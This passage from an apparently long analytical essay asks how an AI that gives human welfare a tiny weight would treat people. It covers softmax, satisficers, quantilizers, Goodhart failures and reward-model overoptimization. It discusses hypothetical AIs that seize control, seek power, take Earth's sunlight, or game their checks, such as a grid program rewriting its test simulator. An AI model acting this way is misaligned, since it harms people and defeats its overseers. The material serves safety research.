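| One kilowatt for a year | about 55 million | 5.6 | 1 | 0 |

An AI with the Sun's energy available would use 75 million years of sunlight on the search if it gave human welfare full weight, and 47 minutes of sunlight if it gave welfare a trillionth of that weight. Its effort would fall almost a trillionfold, but the search result would fall only from 13.4 standard deviations to 11.1.

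Dividing N by a trillion always removes about 40 bits. The AI with the Sun starts with 133 bits and still has 93. The AI with a gigawatt starts with 45 and ends up with about seven, which is equivalent to choosing the best of 110 designs. The AI with a kilowatt takes the first design it thinks of, because considering a second would raise the expected best score by only 0.56 standard deviations, and at a trillionth of the weight that isn't worth 100 joules.

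So a small weight can keep a search short only if the AI has little energy or if examining each design takes a great deal of it. For the AI with the Sun to examine only a few dozen designs, each one would have to take as much energy to examine as the Sun puts out in about seven minutes. A planner that builds good designs step by step, instead of drawing them at random, would need even less energy to reach a given score.

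The assumption of a bell curve matters here too. DasGupta and colleagues also consider the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. The best of n draws from it is typically about 0.46n, so a trillionfold cut in the number of draws would cut the best score a trillionfold. If H has a fixed maximum, its best score can't keep growing in proportion to n, and if that maximum is easy to reach, a shorter search may lose nothing.

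### Choosing by odds

The Boltzmann optimizer, as the first section showed, searches much more weakly when the weight is small. Machine-learning researchers call its rule softmax. The probability of an option is proportional to

p₀ × exp(U/T)

where p₀ is the option's probability under some reference distribution, such as what the AI would do by habit. T is called the temperature. It sets how large a difference in U must be before it has much effect on the choice.

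Since U is a sum, exp(U/T) equals exp(A/T) times exp(wH/T). If A and H are independent under the reference distribution, the first factor doesn't affect welfare. The second makes higher values of H more likely. If H follows a bell curve, this factor shifts the whole curve up by wσ²/T without changing its width.

Let σ be 1 and T be 0.1. At a weight of 1, average welfare rises by ten standard deviations, which is far beyond anything the AI would do by habit. At a weight of a trillionth, it rises by 10⁻¹¹ standard deviations. The strength of the search, measured by the KL divergence from the reference distribution, falls even faster, from 50 nats to 5 × 10⁻²³ nats, because the divergence is half the square of the shift.

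In the worked example, digital minds score about 7.6 points higher on H than present-day people. Under softmax with T = 0.1 and a weight of a trillionth, that difference multiplies the odds in their favor by 1.00000000008. An AI whose habits would rarely lead it to create such minds would still rarely create them.

In this case, the small weight does mean that the AI pursues welfare only weakly. But T applies to its project as well. To this AI, a full point of welfare and 380 terawatts for its project are each worth a trillionth of a point of U. If it can hardly distinguish two plans that differ by a point of welfare, it can hardly distinguish two that differ by 380 terawatts, which would be surprisingly wasteful for a superintelligence. To save power reliably on that scale, it would need a T well below 10⁻¹², and then it would pursue welfare strongly too.

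Developers could deliberately build an AI that searches weakly, but they have a reason not to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses limiting how hard an AI optimizes, on the theory that exploiting a flawed reward takes more searching than doing what the developers intended. It rejects this approach because the limit would weaken all of the AI's planning. It suggests that training an AI to plan only a short way ahead is more promising, since this needn't hurt its performance on short tasks.

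### Where the temperature comes from

Economists have an explanation for why a sensible agent might choose probabilistically. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models someone who doesn't know what their options are worth but can find out more. Learning lowers their overall payoff in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty, roughly as if they paid a fee for each yes-or-no question. They can ask any questions they like, or none.

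Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy is a form of softmax. T is replaced by λ, the payoff the person gives up for each unit of information, and the reference probabilities are how often the person would pick each option on average, given what they knew at the start. Multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect as dividing λ by it. An AI with a trillionth of the weight on welfare would therefore choose among designs as if it had to give up a trillion times as much payoff for each unit of information about them.

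If gathering information takes enough effort, the person doesn't gather any and takes whatever looked best at the start. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a commuter knows how long the train takes but not whether the buses are fast. If the train is good enough, there is no point in checking the bus timetable.

An AI might face a similar choice between a familiar way of looking after people, worth 0.6 points of H, and an untested one that is equally likely to be worth one point or nothing. Under Matějka and McKay's conditions, it stops asking questions and takes the familiar option once the penalty per nat of information exceeds about 1.2w. This could be good for people whose lives are already going well, since an AI's first idea of how to help them is probably more ordinary than one it finds after a long search.

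However, getting information would have to take a great deal of energy. At a weight of a trillionth, 1.2w comes to about ten hours of the Sun's output, out of the billion years that the AI controls. If the AI's temperature comes only from the energy needed to get information, the temperature will be so low that the AI will act almost exactly like a maximizer, which agrees with the table.

Softmax depends on measuring information in this way. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures can lead to other rules, in which the agent behaves as if it added random noise to each option's value and chose the option with the highest total. If the noise stays the same size while w shrinks, it eventually outweighs the weighted differences in welfare, whatever its distribution.

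A temperature can also come from training. Developers often reward a language model for good answers and penalize it for drifting from how it behaved at the start. If the penalty is T times the KL divergence from the starting model, the ideal result of training is exactly softmax, with the starting model as the reference. Welfare with a weight of a trillionth in that reward would barely change how the model treats people. (The weight in a reward may differ from the weight in the values that the model ends up with.)

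This works only if the penalty applies to the model's whole range of behavior. Ryan Carey points out in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that an agent that maximizes a score minus a penalty for each unusual action still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the score badly overrates that action, the agent can do unlimited harm.

### Stopping at good enough

Someone who wants a decent flat may take the first one that meets their requirements. Economists call this satisficing. A satisficing AI would accept any plan whose expected utility reached some threshold, so it might seem to have no reason to go to extremes.

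If an AI cares only slightly about people, how well they do depends heavily on whether its threshold applies to total U or separately to H. Suppose the AI accepts any plan with a total U of at least 0.95. A plan that scores 0.95 on the project qualifies even if everyone dies, since welfare could add at most a trillionth. If the AI also had a separate threshold for H, say 0.8, it would have to meet both, and the weight would make no difference to how well people did.

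Even a separate threshold sets only a minimum. Arbital points out that a rule accepting any plan with a 95 percent chance of success also accepts one with a 99.999999 percent chance, however extreme. The AI may take the extreme plan simply because that was the first one it thought of.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well, so if the AI can easily rewrite itself, becoming one may be the simplest way to reach its threshold.

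A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. A game show flips a coin and gives her eight if she loses. If she wins, it offers her nine, and if she turns those down, it offers her ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the coin toss, she will hold out for ten, so she can expect exactly nine.

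Others objected that a satisficer already expecting to meet its target has no reason to change, and that satisficing can mean two things. An agent might want the average number of paperclips to be at least nine, or it might value each paperclip up to the ninth and none after that. The first agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten, while the second would much prefer nine for certain. The second agent is a maximizer whose utility has a ceiling, like the AI in the pink car example.

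Requiring the AI to stay above its threshold forever doesn't fix this. One reply in the discussion points out that the AI could reach the threshold and then blind itself, so that no bad news could lower its expectations. An AI that satisficed on human welfare this way might stop checking on people as soon as it believed they were fine.

Armstrong's argument also requires the AI to have some way of building or becoming a maximizer, but according to Arbital, such opportunities are everywhere. At many steps in the AI's reasoning, taking the best answer is as easy as taking a random good one. Even a lazy person might build a powerful AI to do their work, because that takes less effort in the end.

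### When the other aims are easily satisfied

A limit on how much the project could use would help people more than a limit on welfare. If the project had everything it could use, an AI that gave people even a trillionth of its concern would have no competing use for whatever was left.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes using this effect on present-day AIs. Some of an AI's unwanted preferences may be easy to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it high scores as long as they didn't catch it undermining them. The essay compares this to feeding people, who can attend to other things once they aren't hungry. If the AI also wants to be helpful, that wish may then have more influence over what it does.

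When some of an AI's preferences are satisfied, all the others, good or bad, gain influence. If 90 percent of its motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10 percent is a desire for power, the AI will mostly want power once the 90 percent is satisfied. A concern for people that made up a trillionth of its motivation would become a main motive only if practically every other aim were satisfied, and a single aim that could always use more energy would prevent that.

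Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to keep working as AIs become more powerful. Suppose developers give an AI something it values at 99 percent of the best outcome they could easily offer it. If all its unwanted preferences can be satisfied this easily and it trusts the developers completely, it has no reason to try to seize control unless it thinks its chance of success is above 99 percent. An AI powerful enough to take control of the Sun would probably be that confident.

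### Choosing at random from the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit a search without a threshold. It ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as what a human might do, and picks at random from the top few percent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth can cause at most ten times as much expected harm as sampling from the whole distribution, and one that picks from the top hundredth can cause at most a hundred times as much.

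If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. If there are 10,000 apples, a quantilizer that picks from the top hundredth takes the rotten one at most one time in a hundred, while a maximizer takes it every time if it looks the best.

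A quantilizer uses only the ranking of its options, so it ranks designs for people in the same order at any weight. As with satisficing, the effect of the weight depends on whether the AI applies the rule to people separately or to its plans as a whole. Suppose A and H are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, and the AI picks from the top 1% of its options. If it picks among designs for people, average welfare rises by 2.7 standard deviations, whether the weight is 1 or a trillionth. If it instead picks among complete plans with a weight of a trillionth, the ranking depends almost entirely on the project, and average welfare rises by 2.7 trillionths of a standard deviation.

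A maximizer with a fixed budget for people would choose the same design whether its weight on human welfare was small or large. How a quantilizer divides up its decisions matters more than the size of that weight.

The bound on harm is useful only if the trusted distribution is fairly safe. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. If it covered everything an AI could do with 380 terawatts, most of the actions in it might be harmful. The bound also weakens when an AI makes many decisions. If it picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, some sequences of actions could become ten billion times more likely than under the trusted distribution.

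Taylor's guarantee suits cases where the AI's scores can miss harms but not benefits. Carey finds that if the hidden harms are limited, the AI may do better by maximizing. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, quantilizing guarantees nothing, and only imitating the trusted distribution gives a guarantee. Carey thinks this last case is the right model for an AI that acts freely in the world, since anything it does might have enormous consequences. That would be true of an AI that controlled the Sun.

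Arbital still sees one important advantage over satisficing: a quantilizer is less likely to build a maximizer. MIRI explains that building one may be effective but would be very unusual under the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it.

### Aiming for a range, and soft maximizing

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a range of acceptable results set by its user, rather than ranking outcomes by a single score. In the paper's example, the agent should buy ten apples or oranges in total and pay at most one euro for each.

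The agent uses a model of what its actions lead to to work out which average results it can still reach from each situation. It then considers several actions, gives each one a target, and chooses among them with probabilities that keep the overall average within the range. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target and repeats the process. Many courses of action usually qualify, so the designers can add rules that favor cautious ones.

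This agent could paint one car pink and stop. If its user asks for a chance of success between 95 and 97 percent, it would fail by converting the galaxies into pink cars to reach 99.999 percent. Likewise, an AI that aimed for a range of human welfare would have no reason to keep raising H with drugs or digital minds once H was in that range.

However, the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that has to buy ten pieces of fruit on average could flip a coin and buy either twenty or none. Similarly, a coin toss between a perfect life for everyone and a dead planet would meet a target of 0.5 for average welfare. The additional rules have to prevent such gambles. The range also sets no exchange rate, so if welfare is one of the listed requirements, the AI can't trade it for progress on the project, and it no longer cares only a trillionth as much about people.

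Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an AI that tries to raise a score without fully maximizing it. The score measures people's power, meaning how many different goals each person could reach, and the AI doesn't try to guess which goals they have. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit of power. Under this score, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit.

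The AI chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher scores, to avoid the risks of pushing the score too far. All scores are negative, and the odds between two actions depend on the ratio of their scores, raised to some finite power. If one action scores −1, another scores −2 and the power is five, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose the first. This matters for small weights because multiplying both scores by a trillionth leaves the ratio, and therefore the odds, unchanged. In ordinary softmax, the odds depend on the difference between the scores, so with T = 0.1 the same change would take them from 22,000 to 1 to almost even.

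So even a soft search need not become softer as the weight falls. It does so under ordinary softmax because T is a fixed amount of utility, and a smaller weight makes every difference in welfare smaller compared with it. In Heitzig and Potham's rule there is no such amount. (If the AI added a large score for its project before taking the ratio, welfare would again make almost no difference.)

### What a weak pursuit leaves people with

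If an AI searched only weakly for ways to improve human welfare, how people fared would depend on everything else it did, and it might do everything else very thoroughly. A weak search would still make the worst outcomes in the earlier examples less likely, because those come from strong searches. An AI that examined 110 designs, for instance, would be unlikely to come across digital minds in constant pleasure.

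The softmax calculation assumed that the project and human welfare were independent. If they are correlated, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, average welfare moves by (r + w)/T, where r is the correlation and w is the weight on welfare. Suppose plans that are good for the project tend to be somewhat bad for people, with a correlation of −0.3. At T = 0.1 and a weight of a trillionth, welfare falls by three standard deviations, and the AI's concern for people reduces that fall by only a hundred-billionth of a standard deviation. The weight would have to be 0.3 to cancel the fall.

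Sunlight is an example of such a conflict, since the light that reaches the Earth adds about 450 times as much to this AI's utility as a full point of welfare does. Let T be 10⁻¹¹. When the AI chooses between two ways of treating people that differ by a full point of H, it prefers the better one by only 1.1 to 1. It prefers taking the Earth's sunlight to leaving it by about 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1, unless its habits strongly favor leaving it.

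This AI pursues human welfare very mildly, and it would almost certainly take the sunlight and let everyone freeze. With a much higher T, it might leave the sunlight alone, but only because it would also pursue its own project carelessly. With a much lower T, it would search hard for a good design for people but still take the sunlight.

Pursuing the project with a milder decision rule than maximization doesn't remove the conflict either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in a broad class of decision-makers that tend to seek power. Most projects go better with more energy, even when the AI doesn't insist on the best result. An AI that wanted only a few trillion paperclips could still need the land that people live on.

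A weak pursuit of welfare would be enough for people to go on roughly as they do now, with little help or interference, if the AI's other aims happened not to affect them, for instance because it worked around a distant star and had no use for ours. But an AI that took apart the Earth for its project would have to search hard enough to find people somewhere else to live.

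## How far welfare falls when a slightly wrong measure is maximized

An AI that searches hard for the highest H could still do people a lot of good even if H is slightly wrong. Some errors in H only reduce what people gain from the search. Others leave people no better off than a randomly chosen design would, and some leave them much worse off.

Let V be how well people actually fare under a design, and let X be the error, so that H = V + X.

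### Two ways a measure can fail

An AI that picks the design with the highest H favors designs with a high V, but also designs with a high X, which is the optimizer's curse again. An employer who hires whoever does best in a one-hour interview will likewise hire some people who were just lucky that day. In their 2018 classification of the ways measures fail, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* describes it as probably the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Discounting corrects the AI's expectations, but if every design's score is equally noisy, it doesn't change which design comes first.

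Extremal Goodhart, as in the case of the very tall Robert Wadlow, is harder to anticipate. Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to treat cancer by watching surgeons cut out tumors. Its score depends on how many cancer cells are left after each operation. It can then use a scalpel as the surgeons did, use a laser, which works much better, or dissolve the patient in acid, which leaves no cancer cells. In every operation it has seen, fewer cancer cells meant a better result for the patient. The laser and the acid are both new to it, and the acid gets the highest score. Watching more operations wouldn't help, because no surgeon uses acid.

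Armstrong suggests that the AI could also look at what else successful operations have in common. The patients tend to survive, thank the surgeon and pay more taxes, and they are more prone to dementia because they live longer. An AI that tried to preserve all these features would reject the acid. But it would also prod patients to thank it and make sure they remained at risk of dementia.

So he proposes that people tell the AI which features it can ignore, and that the AI increase the good ones only until they stop occurring together as they usually do. Freedom from pain usually goes with a good life, for example. The AI would relieve people's pain but stop before keeping them drugged and cheerful all the time, whereas an AI that maximizes H would have no reason to stop there.

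### When the error is independent of welfare

Suppose V and X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a design scores 10 on H, its expected welfare is 5, because V and X vary equally and so contribute equally, on average, to a high score. The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove, gives an expected welfare of

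H × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. If the error were three times as spread out as welfare, a score of 10 would mean an expected welfare of only 1.

In this case, people always gain if the AI searches harder. At H = 20, expected welfare is 10. Even at H = 10, the chance that people end up below average is less than one in a trillion. When the AI with the Sun's energy drew designs at random, its best one scored 13.4 standard deviations above average with full weight on welfare and 11.1 with a trillionth of the weight. If half the variance of H were error, expected welfare would be 9.5 and 7.8 standard deviations above average. The error would reduce the gain by 29 percent, and the tiny weight would reduce what remained by about 17 percent.

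The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height isn't. If two strangers' heights add up to 14 feet, both are probably very tall. If their combined wealth is a billion dollars, one of them is probably very rich and the other isn't. In the same way, if the error X is heavy-tailed and welfare V isn't, an extremely high H almost always comes from an extreme error and ordinary welfare.

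The table compares a bell-curve error with a heavy-tailed one that has the same standard deviation. (Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + X²)².)

| Score on H | Expected welfare with a bell-curve error | Expected welfare with a heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected welfare is highest at a score of about 3 and then falls back toward the average of 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever V and X are independent and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. It also proves that if the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected welfare rises without limit as the score does.

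With heavy tails, the length of the search matters much more. If an AI picked the best of about 100 designs, that design would typically score just under 4 and have an expected welfare of about 1.4. If it picked the best of 10²⁸, the design would typically score above a billion, but its expected welfare would be a few billionths. A small weight could therefore help people by shortening the search. But heavy tails also give the AI more reason to keep looking, because the next design could always score far higher than the best so far.

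An H with a maximum, such as one on a scale from 0 to 1, can't be heavy-tailed in this way. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded score prevents the problem, but they warn that capping a score can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

How bad it is to fall back to the average depends on which designs the average covers. The average would be an ordinary life if the AI chose among the ways people already live, but it would contain nobody if the AI chose among all possible arrangements of the matter it had set aside for people. Carlsmith has the larger set in mind when he states the argument from extremal Goodhart. A harder search covers a much larger space, where H and V may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, having the highest possible H is no evidence about V, so people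 should expect whatever V a random point in the space has.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. If the error is independent of welfare, people typically end up no worse off than if the AI had chosen at random. An outcome as bad as the acid can occur only if designs with a high error also tend to have low welfare.

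Even when errors have light tails, maximizing the measure can fail to produce high welfare if the error depends on welfare. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error X is zero unless welfare V is between −1 and 1, where X follows a bell curve twice as wide as V's. Nearly all the highest scores then come from designs in that range with large errors, so expected welfare stays below about 1 however hard the AI searches.

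### Leaving out something people value

H could also be wrong because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI that controls several things people care about, but whose measure includes only some of them. People want more of each, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. If the AI settles on a final state, everything its measure omits must be at its floor. Otherwise the AI could still take resources from something omitted and use them to raise its score.

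One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. An AI whose measure includes only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to their floors. If the floors are zero, the total is 14.1, a loss of 29 percent.

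The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or terrible. This holds, for example, if values and costs both add up across the things people care about, and each further gain in any of them adds less value relative to its cost. The second is that something the measure omits has a low enough floor. For any level of welfare, however terrible, there is a floor low enough that the AI eventually pushes people below that level.

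The theorem holds whatever search method the AI uses, as long as it eventually gets the highest score its measure allows. How badly people fare depends on how low the omitted things can go. If H left out only music, people might lose music and little else, but if it left out pain, they could end up in a state far worse than death.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. People can stop the AI from changing anything its measure omits, or they can keep giving it new measures as circumstances change. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state. Neither seems workable for an AI that controls the Sun. People couldn't make it accept a new measure, and if it had to move them off the Earth, it could hardly keep everything else about their lives the same.

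### Measures learned from human choices

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, so researchers can use it to study what happens as a proxy is optimized more and more strongly.

In the most recent of these experiments, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the true value of each answer and used it to choose between the answers in up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained much smaller proxy models on these choices. For each proxy, they picked the answer it scored highest out of N, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true score reached at any N.

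This peak rose very slowly with M, the number of comparisons, roughly in proportion to √log M. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 80 percent for √M.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simple model in which the true values of the options are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Even if every comparison bears on the choice at hand, the expected gain in true value can't exceed

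σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M))

however the AI uses the data. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. A trillion comparisons would raise it only to 7.5. The expected gain also can't exceed σ√(2K), where K is the strength of the search in nats, so a search is wasted once K is much larger than ln M. The AI with the Sun's energy examined about 10²⁸ designs even at a weight of a trillionth, so it would need around 5 × 10²⁷ comparisons to make full use of its search.

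However, the formula assumes that the AI can learn nothing about how good one design is from people's opinions of the others. An AI that understood why people preferred some designs could presumably learn much more from the same comparisons.

Gao and colleagues ran the original version of this experiment in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. To test the effect of proxy size, the researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They raised the proxy's score in two ways, by picking the highest-scoring of n answers and by using reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

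With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For the best of n, the true score followed

d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve for the best of n peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about five million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to the best of 1,000, then tested it on new data up to the best of 60,000.

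They think extremal Goodhart mainly causes the fall. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may have learned to always score longer answers higher, and a hard enough search will then find answers that are much too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the true score fell. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

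*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments of the answers as a stand-in for the true score.

Heavy tails probably don't explain these results. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the distributions were mostly close to a bell curve. A deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found nothing dramatic either, though it couldn't cover all possible texts. They suspect that the true score falls because error and true value are linked: texts with very high errors tend to have features people dislike. If they're right, the language models are more like the cancer AI than the employer with the lucky interviewees.

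The curves imply an unlimited loss if we extend them far enough. But Gao and colleagues warn against relying on them for AIs capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose. The experiments also measured the quality of answers to questions, which is very different from how well people's lives go.

### How much H would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when maximizing a flawed measure ends in catastrophe. They compare two robots. One has random, untrained controls, so it falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random objective, so it probably rearranges the world into something nobody would want. They define a catastrophe as any outcome whose value is below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

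How far welfare falls depends on how competent the AI is. Another of their examples is a program that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages occur because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so a capable program loosens the limits on the sensors and rewrites the simulator to keep passing the tests. A less capable program wouldn't get its code accepted.

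They prove a minimum for how much information about people's preferences H must contain for a highly capable AI to stay above the threshold. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of such outcomes the AI would have to go through before reaching one it could bring about.

Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, that the AI can bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a billion, and that we want an acceptable result at least half the time. By their formula, H must then contain about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Language models learn from far more human writing than that. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding program might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

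The proof assumes that the AI can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. A second version allows for groups of equally good outcomes, but the AI still can't infer anything about how good one group is from another. People's preferences surely have more structure than that. For example, someone who wants to live near their children in one house would usually also want to live near them in another.

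Marklund and colleagues also prove Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, there is some H containing that much information and some strength of search that together leave people better off than a policy chosen with no information. This is consistent with the experiments, where the true score rose and then fell. But an AI that maximizes H has no reason to stop at the strength that suits people, and a tiny weight would make it stop there only by luck.

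### How different the values have to be

Carlsmith asks how extreme the optimization must be before a small difference in values does serious harm. He thinks paperclips are a misleading example, because they have so little in common with human values that even pursuing them mildly leaves people with almost nothing. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three is harder to judge. It might have to optimize very hard for those concepts before its behavior differed much from what people wanted.

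Ethical theories can be similar in this way. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the highest average. They agree completely when the number of people is fixed, but may disagree sharply once someone can create billions of new people. So an H might work well if the AI considered only ways for existing people to live on Earth, but be disastrous if the AI considered every arrangement of matter.

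The argument for fragile values may also prove too much. Carlsmith points out that it sets no lower limit on how small a harmful difference in values can be, and humans' values differ too. On most everyday questions, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of San Francisco Bay.

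If every small difference in values were fatal, we should dread one another's ideal futures, and even our own future selves, who might care about slightly different things after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, but he thinks people who use the argument about AIs need to explain why it doesn't apply to humans. They could say that humans would agree after enough reflection, but he considers that a convenient claim that nobody has yet defended.

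Another explanation is that no human has ever had the power to arrange the universe to their liking. People with different values live together partly because laws and other people's power restrain each of them. Nothing would restrain an AI that controls the Sun, so this explanation gives people little reason to feel reassured.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that, by the same reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Each new person has somewhat different values and leaves everyone else with a smaller share of power, yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million. Someone else replied that ordinary life rarely reaches the extremes where slightly different values favor very different outcomes.

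The kind of difference probably matters more than its size. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has noted that in each of Yudkowsky's best-known examples, the AI's values lack one thing entirely, such as boredom, consciousness or contact with reality. In the model with the website, such omissions can do a lot of damage. An H that includes everything but weighs some of it wrongly can do much better. If the website's AI counted well-being at 80 percent of its true importance, the total would be 19.9 out of 20, and even at 50 percent it would be 19.4.

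These good results depend on diminishing returns. If the AI could always convert a unit of well-being into a unit of revenue, it would push well-being to its floor even if it valued a unit of well-being at 99 percent of a unit of revenue. An AI with a slightly wrong balance between pleasure and freedom might therefore give people plenty of both or hardly any freedom, depending on the tradeoff between them under H and the available technology.

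### Whether a small budget limits the damage

A small budget does limit some harms. In the example with digital minds, reducing the weight from a thousandth to a trillionth cut their number from about 10²² to about 10¹³. If those minds suffered in a way that H didn't measure, the smaller weight would mean a billion times less suffering.

A small weight on human welfare doesn't protect people who already exist, because an AI that controls the Sun decides what happens to all of them, however little energy it uses on them. A small weight can even make a nearly correct welfare measure H more dangerous, because familiar ways of living use a lot of energy.

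Suppose H measures the average welfare of the eight billion people alive today on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI can give them either present-day lives or lives in a small simulation. H is 0.9 for present-day lives, which is accurate, and 0.8 for lives in the simulation, which is much too high. Present-day lives take eight billion units, or 8 × 10⁻¹³ of the AI's resources, and the simulation takes almost nothing. The extra 0.1 in H is worth 0.1w to the AI, so it chooses present-day lives only if w is above 8 × 10⁻¹².

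At full weight, people keep the lives they have, and the error in H does no harm. At a weight of one trillionth, they end up in the simulation, even though H correctly ranks it below the lives they had. The AI gets to this outcome just by saving energy, without searching for anything extreme.

A large budget has dangers too, since it lets the AI consider strange designs that would use a whole star. But a very small one rules out the familiar designs and leaves mostly ones that nobody has lived in, where H is least likely to be right. An AI could allow for this by marking down designs it had little evidence about. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which similar pessimism reduced the harm from optimizing a reward model too far. At a weight of a trillionth, though, the AI would have to mark the simulation down from 0.8 to below 0.1 before it let people keep their present lives.

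## What trained models and human donors show

The arguments so far rest mostly on calculation. A researcher could test them directly by giving an AI two goals, lowering the weight on one, and seeing whether the AI pursued that goal less. Nobody can run this test on an AI that controls the Sun, but developers often train language models on several rewards at once, and some have varied the weights.

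The closest test is in *GDPO*, a 2026 Nvidia paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues. They rewarded language models for solving competition mathematics problems and for keeping their answers short, then lowered the weight on shortness.

### Cutting the weight on short answers

An answer earned one point if it was correct and one point if it was no longer than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers multiplied the length point by 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 and left the correctness point unchanged. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 500 steps and tested it on several sets of problems, including one from the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. Before training, 85.6 percent of the model's AIME answers were over the limit.

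They compared two training methods. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. GRPO adds up each answer's points, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Liu and colleagues think GRPO loses information. In a group of two answers where one earns nothing, the scores are the same whether the other earns one point or two. Their method, GDPO, does the subtraction and division separately for correctness and for length. It then applies the weights, adds the two scores, and rescales the totals across the whole batch of problems.

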